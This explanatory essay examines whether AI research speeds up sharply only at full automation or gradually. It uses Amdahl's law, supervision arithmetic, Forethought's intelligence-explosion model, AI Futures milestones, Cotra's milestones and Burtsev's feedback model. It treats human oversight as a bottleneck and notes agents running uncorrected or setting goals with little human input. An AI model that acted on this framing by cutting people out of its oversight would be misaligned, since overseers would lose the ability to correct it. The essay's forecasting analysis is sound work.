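# From AI as a Research Tool to AI as Autonomous Research Labor

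## What a research task consists of, and the difference between helping with it and completing it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems. People form ideas about how to improve a model, write code to test them, run the tests on large and costly computers, and use the results to decide what to try next. Until about 2023 people did nearly all of this themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how work then changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. Staff first asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their files. Coding agents followed in 2025. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs, read the results and go on to the next action without waiting for a person. By 2026 agents at Anthropic could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In *AI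 agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimated that its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help.

Researchers disagree about whether getting help with a task and handing it over are two points on one scale. Both save time, which makes that view natural. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a research task contains.

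### The six phases of a research project

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, modeled its list on O\*NET, a database that economists use to split about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists was too vague to be useful (one item is roughly "analyze problems and develop solutions involving computers"), so Epoch AI wrote a more detailed list for AI companies and grouped the tasks into six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same six as the phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

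A small project shows what a research task consists of. A team trains language models, which learn by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers to fit example text. One researcher suspects that a model would learn more if it saw the most reliable examples first, and she wants to test this.

Before the idea gets any computer time, somebody has to choose it. OpenAI describes this phase as deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. Here it means picking the data-ordering test over everything else the team could run that week. An AI tool can list or rank ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts did. An agent that did the whole phase would choose the idea itself and commit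 the computers to it. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up.

Design turns the hunch into a plan. The team decides how to tell reliable examples from doubtful ones, how long the model should train on the reliable half before it sees the rest, and what the result should beat. A tool comments on the researcher's draft of the plan, while an agent writes the plan itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, one agent that Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2026 came up with almost exactly this test. It planned to train the model for two passes on the half of the examples whose labels looked most trustworthy, then for three passes on all of them, with each adjustment half as large.

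The build phase produces code and datasets, such as a program that sorts the examples, a changed training script, or a test of the finished model. The difference between a tool and an agent is easiest to see in this phase. With a tool, the researcher asks for a function, reads it, pastes it in and finds out whether it works. An agent makes the change across all the files, runs the script, reads the error and fixes it.

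Then researchers have to run the training. For a small model, this can be as simple as starting the program. For a large one, Chan and colleagues point out, researchers must spread the work over many machines and watch for signs of failure, and they often intervene based on rules of thumb. A tool can help by explaining an error message, while an agent can find the cause and confirm a fix, as in an incident Anthropic describes. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text for context and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two to three days.

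In the analysis phase, the researcher checks whether the new ordering helped and whether the gain is real or luck. A tool draws the graphs and points out patterns, while an agent also runs follow-up tests, such as removing one ingredient of the method at a time to see which ones matter. The last phase, communication, covers the write-up, the feedback and the report to whoever decides what happens next. Wen and colleagues' agents did a version of this by posting their findings to a shared forum. Epoch AI suspects that some communication tasks may disappear, since AI systems with other ways of sharing information may not need to write memos.

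Researchers also have more to do after an idea works on a small model. According to OpenAI, the remaining steps include writing evaluations, building the infrastructure to test the improvement at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and adding the idea to the main training run for the next model. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

### Augmentation and substitution

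Suppose the researcher asks a chatbot for the sorting code and does the rest herself, saving an afternoon. This is augmentation, in which AI does parts of the task and a person does the rest, so output still depends on the person's time. Under substitution, AI does the whole task, and output no longer depends on her time. She, or another AI system, asks whether reliable-first ordering helps and gets back an answer the team can act on.

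Much research work falls between helping with a task and completing it, with an agent doing nearly everything. We can classify this work by its human steps, which are the parts of a research task that wait for a person, such as choosing a direction or judging a result. An intervention is a human step in which a person corrects or redirects an agent partway through, for example because it has sorted the examples the wrong way round. End-to-end completion means finishing the task from assignment to usable result with no human step in between.

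Even a very short human step can slow research. If the agent building the test stops at eleven at night to ask which model to use, and the researcher answers at nine the next morning, the project loses ten hours, even though her reply takes only a minute. If she supervises fifty agents, their questions queue up, and the number she can answer in a day limits how much all fifty can produce.

Epoch AI rates each of its tasks by how much of the work AI does. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it assists while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it works end to end with little or no human involvement. In the terms above, everything from 1 to 4 is augmentation, although a 4 can look much like a 5 from the outside. The ratings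 are Epoch AI's own estimates, which it calls quite subjective.

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Short of full automation, they decline to draw a clean line between areas where AI augments researchers and areas where it replaces them, because real workflows mix the two in complicated ways. This is reasonable because whether AI has done "the whole task" depends on where one says the task begins and ends.

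*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was then working independently, set a single agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. He left it alone for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training time. The same changes made training 11% faster on a somewhat larger model. The agent completed each experiment end to end, since nobody stepped in between the idea and the measurement, but it did not complete the whole project by itself. Karpathy had written a plain text file specifying what the agent should do, what it must leave alone and when it should stop. He had also picked a goal that a computer could score, in a program of only 630 lines.

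So the human steps had moved to the edges of the work, and each experiment had far fewer of them. Much of the dispute is about whether this is nearly the same as having no human steps.

### Copies, speed and experiment compute

As a worker, an AI system has two advantages over a person that have nothing to do with how clever it is.

A company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies of it as its computers allow, each on different work, so it can expand a research team without hiring people who took years to train. Wen and colleagues started nine copies. According to Anthropic, each had its own workspace, and all of them shared a forum and a storage system. The copies worked on how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one, a stand-in for people who must one day supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score ran from 0 (no better than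 the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as a strong model trained on correct answers). Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 for each hour a copy worked. Wen and colleagues add that thousands of copies could in principle do months of human research in hours.

The other advantage is serial speed, or how fast one worker can complete steps that must be done in order. An AI copy can work around the clock and already writes code much faster than a person.

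Running more copies of an agent helps when the work can be done in parallel. If the researcher wants to compare ten ways of ordering her data, ten copies can test all ten at once. But if she cannot sensibly choose the second ordering until she has seen what the first one did, the work is serial, and only faster steps will help. Karpathy's agent worked serially, improving one piece of code along one path, and took about four minutes per experiment on average. He wants the next version to run many agents in parallel, more like a research community than a single PhD student.

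Faster thinking can only speed up research so much, because experiments also take time. In Wen and colleagues' project, each training run lasted up to two hours, and an agent that reasoned ten times as fast would have waited just as long for a run to finish. Six runs that each depend on the one before could take twelve hours, however good the agent is.

They also take computers. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, as distinct from the power that runs the AI researchers themselves. In the data-ordering project, the chips that train the test model count as experiment compute and the chips that run the agent do not, though a company may well have to take both from the same stock. Wen and colleagues used less experiment compute by working with small models, partly so that each run would be quick. Testing whether a method works on a company's largest models takes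 far more compute, and a method that worked on small models can fail there. When they tried one of the copies' best ideas on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was half a point, too small to tell from noise. The copies had completed the task they were given. Turning the answer into something Anthropic could use was a different task, which people attempted without success.

OpenAI calls compute a gating factor for progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

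### Why research on AI is the main case

Copies and speed would be useful in any science that a computer can help with, but AI research is special because its output improves the researchers. A better battery doesn't make the chemist who found it better at chemistry. If reliable-first ordering works, however, the next model learns more from the same data and may then do the next round of research. Chan and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which AI systems make software improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, which improve the software further. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion".

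Anthropic says that an AI system able to design its own successor does not exist and is not inevitable. Karpathy's agent was tuning a model much smaller and simpler than itself. But AI companies are well placed to get closer. Toner and colleagues note that their staff know the models' strengths and weaknesses, often get to use new ones before release, and naturally adapt them to their own work. If replacing the human researcher does bring a jump in output, in AI research that jump would produce better AI systems, which would increase output further.

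Does running more copies of an AI, or running it faster, add little to research output until no step needs a human? If so, does output jump when the last human step is removed, even though the tools improved smoothly up to then?

Some people see a threshold at full automation, because as long as any step waits for a person, research can go only as fast as that person works. Others expect a gradual change, because each step that AI takes over lets one person steer more work, which speeds up research long before the last step is automated. Still others think computing power and experiments become the limit, so removing the person helps only as far as there are chips to test the ideas.

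## The case that full automation is a threshold

The idea of a threshold rests on Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest runs at its old pace, so the program always takes at least as long as that part, however many processors are added. The law also applies to research if we treat the hours that need a person as the part that processors cannot share.

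### The cap from human hours

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 of which need a person, and unlimited free copies of an AI can do the other 90 hours of work instantly. The project still takes 10 hours, so it is 10 times faster, and adding more copies can't shorten it further. If only one hour needs a person, the limit is a 100-fold speedup. If no hour does, that limit disappears, and the project's pace depends only on the AI.

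The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

where h is the share of the work that needs a person and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. The part in brackets is the new length of the project as a fraction of the old one. The human hours take as long as ever, and the AI hours shrink by a factor of s. When s is very large, the AI hours all but disappear, which leaves 1/h, the cap.

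| Share of work that needs a person | AI 10 times faster on the rest | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

If a tenth of a project's work needs a person, an AI that does the rest 10 times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster. Making that AI another 100 times faster raises the project's speedup to 9.9 times, which is less than double. In this sense, more copies and speed add little while people still do part of the work.

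If the AI stays 1,000 times as fast as people and gradually takes over their work, automating the first 90% of the work makes the project about 10 times faster. Automating the last 10% makes it another 100 times faster.

The speed-up in the formula rises smoothly as h falls, but most of the rise comes very late, and the case for a threshold requires only this late rise. The project reaches half its final speed-up when the human share is down to about 1/s, or one hour in a thousand for an AI that is 1,000 times faster. The faster the AI, the later the gain comes and the more sudden it looks.

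They hold only if the human hours are fixed. The formula does not allow extra AI work to make up for missing human work. If AI work can do this even partly (economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution), the cap is less strict than the table suggests.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Amdahl's law treats a project as a single chain of work. A company runs many projects at once, and the number of agents its people can supervise also limits its output. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

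Suppose an agent needs 15 minutes of a person's attention every 2 hours, to answer its questions or correct its mistakes. One person can then keep about eight agents busy, and a company with 100 such people can get useful work from about 800. If the company's computers could run 100,000 agents, the other 99,200 would sit idle or continue uncorrected, perhaps in the wrong direction.

Faster thinking doesn't help either. An agent that works ten times as fast comes back with its question after 12 minutes instead of 2 hours, but the person can still answer only four questions an hour. Each answer releases the same amount of work as before, so total output stays the same and the company needs fewer agents to produce it.

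Output rises when agents can work longer between questions. If an agent can work for 16 hours before it needs 15 minutes of a person's time, one person can supervise 64 agents. If agents never need to ask questions, the number of useful agents depends on computing power instead of headcount. In the invented company, the useful workforce would grow from 800 to 100,000, a factor of 125. This arithmetic can't predict whether the growth would take a week or ten years, because that depends on how fast the time between questions lengthens.

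The limit also applies only where unchecked work is worth little. Karpathy's agent could work unattended because a computer scored every experiment.

### What follows when people drop out

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research and development, and could therefore stand in for any remote worker at a leading AI company. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI.

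Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up even before full automation. Even if the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest, researchers could spend far more of their time on those tasks while AI did the others. But they expect a much greater speedup once no such tasks remain. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company could use its training chips to run AI researchers. Forethought thinks these would soon be equivalent to millions of first-rate human researchers. The first systems might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, though Forethought expects that number to fall quickly. It estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. With the extra researchers, it might double every month or two.

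What happens after that depends on the feedback loop, which Forethought explains with a toy model. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and runs on a fixed stock of chips. Two papers contain enough ideas to make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling needs more papers than the last. If each needs three times as many, progress slows down. The two researchers take three months to write six papers, and the four that follow take four and a half months to write 18.

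If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the one before, the two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and the third doubling takes just over a month. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the process, and nobody knows how far off they are.

The question is whether each doubling of the software takes more than twice the work of the one before, or less. Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 1 the doublings come at a steady pace. At r = 0.7 each takes about 35% longer than the one before, and at r = 3 each takes about 63% as long.

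Forethought estimates r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Its initial best guess is between 1 and 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more chips every year to test their ideas on, while automated researchers would have a fixed stock of chips. The lower range is consistent with both a slowdown and an explosion. The essay concludes that an explosion is at least decently likely, which is about the strongest conclusion these estimates support.

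A remaining human step greatly weakens this loop. Suppose that in the toy model a tenth of the work still needs a person, and AI is 100 times faster at the rest. Doubling the software's efficiency makes AI 200 times faster, but by Amdahl's formula the whole project speeds up by only about 4%. The second doubling, which took a month and a half without people, now takes nearly three months. Better AI does little to speed up AI research until the human share is close to zero, so I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires something close to full automation, at least if nothing can replace the human hours.

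### Milestones that AI reaches by replacing people

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Once that happened, he thought, progress would probably accelerate, and more likely than not by a lot. As a result, he expected AI's current weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly.

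Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who appeared on the same program, doubts the acceleration. He gives a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, AI on a fixed stock of chips will improve itself for long enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, has moved towards Kokotajlo's view. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months.

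Kokotajlo's dates are based on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how AI progress changes as AI takes over the research. The model defines its main milestones by whom the AI can replace. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher can replace its researchers too. The latter needs research taste, which the group defines as skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Further milestones compare AI with the best experts in nearly every field.

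The exact definitions are thought experiments. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if it could replace all the human coders at a present-day AI company, using 5% of the company's computing power, and the company would move as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must pass this test and also, using 1% of the computing power, show as much research taste as a staff on which everyone is as good as the best researcher.

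The group's 2026 updates turn these tests into choices a company might face. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as existing when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median guess is that this happens when AI makes coding about 20 times faster, compared with about 2 times when he wrote in August. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of test for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

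This is a slightly odd test for a threshold because it compares an all-AI research staff with an all-human one, and a mixed team might beat both. A company could pass the milestone, keep its researchers because they help, and still have agents waiting for their answers. Unlike today, the waiting would be optional. If people became the bottleneck, the company could leave them out and still have a research staff as good as any human one. Under Amdahl's law, that is enough to remove the cap on speedup, since the company can choose how much of the work people do.

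The simulation uses the same formulas from beginning to end, with no change at any milestone, although the AI Futures Project says that new dynamics appear once coding, and later research, no longer needs people. Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion in the simulation. Some runs go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress fizzles out until more computing power arrives. With the median settings, if better research taste were the only thing driving progress, each doubling in how much AI speeds up research would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of runs.

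The AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast assumed large gains from partly automated research. In December 2025 the group lowered its estimate of those gains, partly because it had overlooked diminishing returns, and this alone pushed back its date for fully automated coding by about two years. The revision favored the threshold view because it meant that AI would speed up research less before full automation.

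The evidence of November 2026 points the other way. Using a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already making progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by then below 4%. They responded by predicting full automation sooner, and all of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. But the same surprise means that AI had sped up research considerably while people were still doing part of the work, which is in tension with the idea that AI speeds up research little until people stop doing any of it.

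### Why the last stage might be short

The threshold matters because its proponents expect the last of the human share to disappear quickly. If that share shrank slowly and steadily from a tenth to nothing over 20 years, the threshold would still exist in the formula but would have little practical importance.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave the most explicit version of this argument in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which their group's later model has replaced. They started with an AI that does all the coding in AI research about 100 times faster than people do. They guessed that research as a whole would go only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next.

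If making coding 100 times faster produces a fivefold gain, Amdahl's formula implies that about 19% of the original work still goes at its old pace. Some of that is waiting for computers rather than human work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that once AI also did the rest of the research, software progress would be about 25 times faster than with people alone.

They then estimated that getting from the coder to the researcher would take people about four years without any help from AI. But AI would already be speeding up research fivefold at the start, and the speedup would grow towards 25-fold along the way. This would shorten the four years to about 0.3 years, or a little under four months. They gave a one in ten chance that it would take about a year or longer. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a somewhat longer median estimate of 0.55 years.

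This reasoning is plausible, though limited. The remaining work to automate at that point is AI research, and the company has just built a system that does AI research very fast. Its staff can also spend all their time on the steps that still need people.

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what might be missing:

- They gave a 15% chance that nothing is, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI, and the first superhuman coder may turn out to be a superhuman researcher as well.
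- They gave 55% to a lack of the right training exercises, such as managing a team of AI coders or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. The AI coders could help to build these.
- The remaining 30% went to a scientific obstacle, for example if research requires learning from a few examples in a way that coding doesn't.

The argument is weakest in the last case. The steps people still do at the end may be the hardest to automate, and then the time that people alone would need could be much longer than four years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's upper figure for a scientific obstacle is 15 years. At five times normal speed, that would take three years, which is a long time to remain just below a cap. The inputs are also not measurements, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the fivefold speed-up is a guess.

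Their later forecasts allow for a slower transition. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of an Automated Coder by November 2027 and of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so his midpoints were roughly a year apart. The update also took into account that a company must train a new model before it benefits from better software, which made very fast progress less likely in the forecast.

Contracts and employment law slow down dismissals, and managers don't like to make them, so some people object that no organization can replace its staff in a matter of months. This is a good objection for a business that has to shed staff before it sees any gain, but it matters less in research. A researcher who stays on the payroll holds up the work only if the agents have to wait for her, and by this stage the agents would already be doing most of it.

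### Whether the last human step ever goes

The last human step may still never disappear. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, expects people to keep one job, deciding what we want, even when AI does all the technical work. 张 reports this view in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on a podcast discussion among three AI researchers. Schulman points out that companies need large teams to shape how a trained model behaves, because people have to judge what it should do in a huge number of situations.

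In the same discussion, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, distinguished research whose goal a computer can measure from research whose goal nobody can state in advance. His example of the second kind is the origin of the GPT models. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing. O'Neill thinks no optimization would have led to that choice, and that nobody knows whether AI could make such a leap.

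Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says a closed loop would require an AI to set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set a new goal, and to keep doing this for a long time without going astray.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, accepts half of the objection, agreeing that self-improving AI will not begin at a precise moment. He still finds it very useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, when people are less and less involved and progress is speeding up in a way that should continue through what would once have been many years' worth of advances. He thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is less likely than not.

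This seems the right reply to an objection about dates. Amdahl's formula requires only a period in which the human share falls from about a tenth to about a thousandth, not an exact date when it reaches zero. If that period is short, "threshold" is a fair word for it. Schulman's point is harder to answer, because the step he has in mind might remain.

If AI did the rest of the work much faster, even a small human role would limit the pace of research. Suppose a research team spends one of its 160 working hours each month settling its goals with a person, and AI does everything else 100 times faster. A month of research then takes about 2.6 hours, including the one-hour meeting. If the AI is 1,000 times faster, the month takes about 70 minutes, and the meeting takes 60 of them. The company could meet once per year of research instead, but AI would then choose the goals for the other eleven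 months.

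## The case that the change is gradual

People who expect a gradual change see the human share of research as a long list of separate steps. In their view, AI takes over these steps one at a time, and the people who used to do them move on to the steps that remain. In the threshold calculation, that share is one quantity that falls to zero.

### People move to the steps that remain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher spends 40 hours on a project: 4 to decide on it, 6 to design the experiment, 14 to build it, 6 to run it, 7 to analyze the results and 3 to write them up. If AI takes over the building, each project takes her 26 hours, so she starts the next one sooner and finishes about one and a half times as many. Once AI also runs the experiments, she finishes twice as many as at the start. When it takes over the analysis and writing too, she finishes four times as many. If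 it then designs the experiments, she finishes ten times as many, while still deciding on every project herself.

The four hours she spends deciding can shrink too. An agent can draw up a shortlist of experiments, and later it can choose the cheap ones itself while she decides only on the expensive ones.

*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, credits the deep learning boom to very large datasets, graphics chips and the automation of one step in research. To train a neural network, researchers need to know how a small change to each of its internal numbers would affect its errors. They once worked out the formulas by hand for every new kind of network, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Then Theano, a software library, and its successors automated this work, and researchers used the time they saved to try networks that nobody would have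 wanted to work out by hand.

Drexler thinks AI research already improves itself through thousands of specialized tools that people join into workflows. Many of the tools are AI systems, and the research they speed up improves them. He contrasts this with the older picture of one machine that rewrites itself. No single tool has to be general, because choosing and coordinating the tools is one more task that AI can take over.

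Drexler also says that relaxing a single bottleneck yields only incremental change, while breaking all of them would mean a revolution. That claim would fit the case for a threshold. His history supports a gradual approach to the last bottleneck, but it doesn't tell us much about what happens once that bottleneck is broken.

### Large speed-ups while people still set the direction

A company that watches only for full automation can miss a lot of acceleration on the way there. METR raised this problem in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because the model was not close to automating it fully.

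The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the odds were nearly even. Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually.

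METR also objected to the step from "not fully automated" to "low risk". It thought AI progress could still speed up massively if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed all the results while people set the overall direction. If setting the direction took 5% of the original work, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 20 times, which is far above anything AI research has seen.

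METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field, not because of Anthropic's evidence.

Under a policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic looks for progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). This threshold doesn't mention full automation. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher giving her own opinion, judged in November that Anthropic had already crossed it, at a time when the company's human researchers were still at work.

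In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the spring of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggests why research could get so much faster before people leave the process. As he understands it, a lot of AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting work that doesn't depend on brilliant ideas, so extremely fast engineers would speed it up a great deal even if their judgment were mediocre. AI with somewhat better judgment than it has now could fill that role, doing what would be months of human work on its own while people supplied the ideas.

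Greenblatt has seen a small version of this in his own projects. The AI often made poor choices about what was worth doing, so he had it do the project much more thoroughly, including plenty of low-value work. The extra AI labor made up for some of the missing judgment, a substitution that Amdahl's formula rules out. However, AI is strongest on software tasks that a computer can easily check, and he expects that excellence at those alone would give only a moderate speed-up before companies hit another bottleneck.

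### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

People draw the line for "full automation" in different places. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) distinguishes three such lines by asking what would happen to output if all the people, or all the machines, suddenly disappeared.

Tractors and harvesters do most of the physical work in farming, but without people to operate them, output would fall to zero. Cotra's first milestone, adequacy, is the point at which removing people would reduce output by less than 100%, so that machines alone make some progress, even if it is slow and clumsy. Parity comes when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner is a pure cost to anyone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar.

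The table uses a hypothetical AI company to show how far apart the lines can be. A value of 1 is the pace at which the company's researchers would work without AI.

| Stage | Pace with people and AI | Pace with AI alone | Lost without people | Lost without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 2 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Just past adequacy | 4 | 0.04 | 99% | 75% |
| Parity | 8 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
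| Cotra's "full automation" | 10 | 7.5 | 25% | 90% |
| Supremacy | 10 | just over 10 | nothing | 90% |

The two losses add up to more than 100% in most rows because people and AI are complements. Each makes the other more productive, so a company that loses one also gets less from the other. At parity, this company would lose 88% of its pace without its people and 88% without its AI. Farming is similar, since Cotra guesses that giving up the machines would cut yields by well over 90%. For the same reason, a company where AI writes nearly all the code can still depend entirely on its staff, so AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much the company would lose if its people left.

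A company could pass adequacy without anyone noticing, because to find out, it would have to send its researchers home and let the agents carry on. No company would do that when its agents were barely able to cope, since the test would slow its research by 99% to show only that the research didn't stop completely. In April 2026, Cotra thought that agents left alone would probably get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing large amounts of terrible code might advance AI research a little over years, and she would not have been totally shocked to learn that the milestone had already been reached.

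Her earlier definition counted research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. She calls that figure arbitrary, and Redwood Research uses about 5%. She also notes that changing the definition can double or triple a forecast when the milestone seems only a few years away. The Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast for 2027 is a stricter kind of parity, since the AI has to match the world's best researchers and not only the company's own staff.

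So a headline like "AI research is now automated" could refer to milestones years apart. In April Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that, with a median date for parity of early 2030. By the same test, her median date for parity in AI production, meaning chips, factories and power plants, was mid-2032. She made these guesses before the acceleration she described in November.

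### A threshold in the strength of the feedback

Some researchers accept that there is a threshold but don't tie it to people leaving the research process. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" blurs this distinction. In a July research note for METR (2026), two staff members observe that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that needs no people. They avoid it as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

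*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration." Suppose that making software 1% better raises the amount of improvement per month by 0.4% directly, and by another 0.7% because the AI that helps with research is more capable. The two effects add up to 1.1, which is more than 1, so monthly improvement grows faster than the software itself and progress keeps speeding up. If the sum were 0.9, progress would slow down in percentage terms. The equation still includes human labor, which does not have to fall to zero for the condition to hold.

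Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by treating the AI company, including its human researchers, as one system. He defines a reproduction number, which works much like the number of people that each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The term χ, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing, integration and training into the next model. The term σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress, because researchers have used up the easier ideas.

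Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, but only half of that gain is realized, and further progress becomes 2% harder. R is then 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5, so the improvement's effects grow from one development cycle to the next. If only a quarter of the gain is realized, R is 0.75 and the effects die away. This realized share, called closure, can be high at a company with many people involved, provided they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently, and low in a fully autonomous workflow if its results fail their tests.

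In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R, because good ideas run out faster too. A company can therefore progress very quickly with R below 1. R can also rise above 1 without the company looking any different, because when R is only slightly above 1, the extra growth is too small to tell from ordinary acceleration. The length of the development cycle limits how fast that growth can be. If each improvement takes six months to feed back into research and R is 1.5, the effect of an improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however fast the research in between.

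Companies can pass an R of 1 together even if none does alone. If two labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements through shared software or people changing jobs, their combined R is 1.1.

Burtsev also simulates the effects of different feedback strengths. He places general AI, meaning broad competence across many tasks, halfway to the limit of current methods, and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

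| Feedback strength (a) | Peak R | Years to general AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

At a strength of 3, R barely rises above 1 and falls back well before general AI arrives. This would not count as a takeoff, but the first wait is almost half as long and the second shrinks from 72 years to about 12. At a strength of 0.5, the loop never comes near sustaining itself, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner.

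The rows are useful mainly for comparison with one another, and the years in them are not forecasts. Burtsev set the version without feedback to match surveys in which experts expected general AI around 2050, and he chose the strengths to produce different kinds of outcome. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly.

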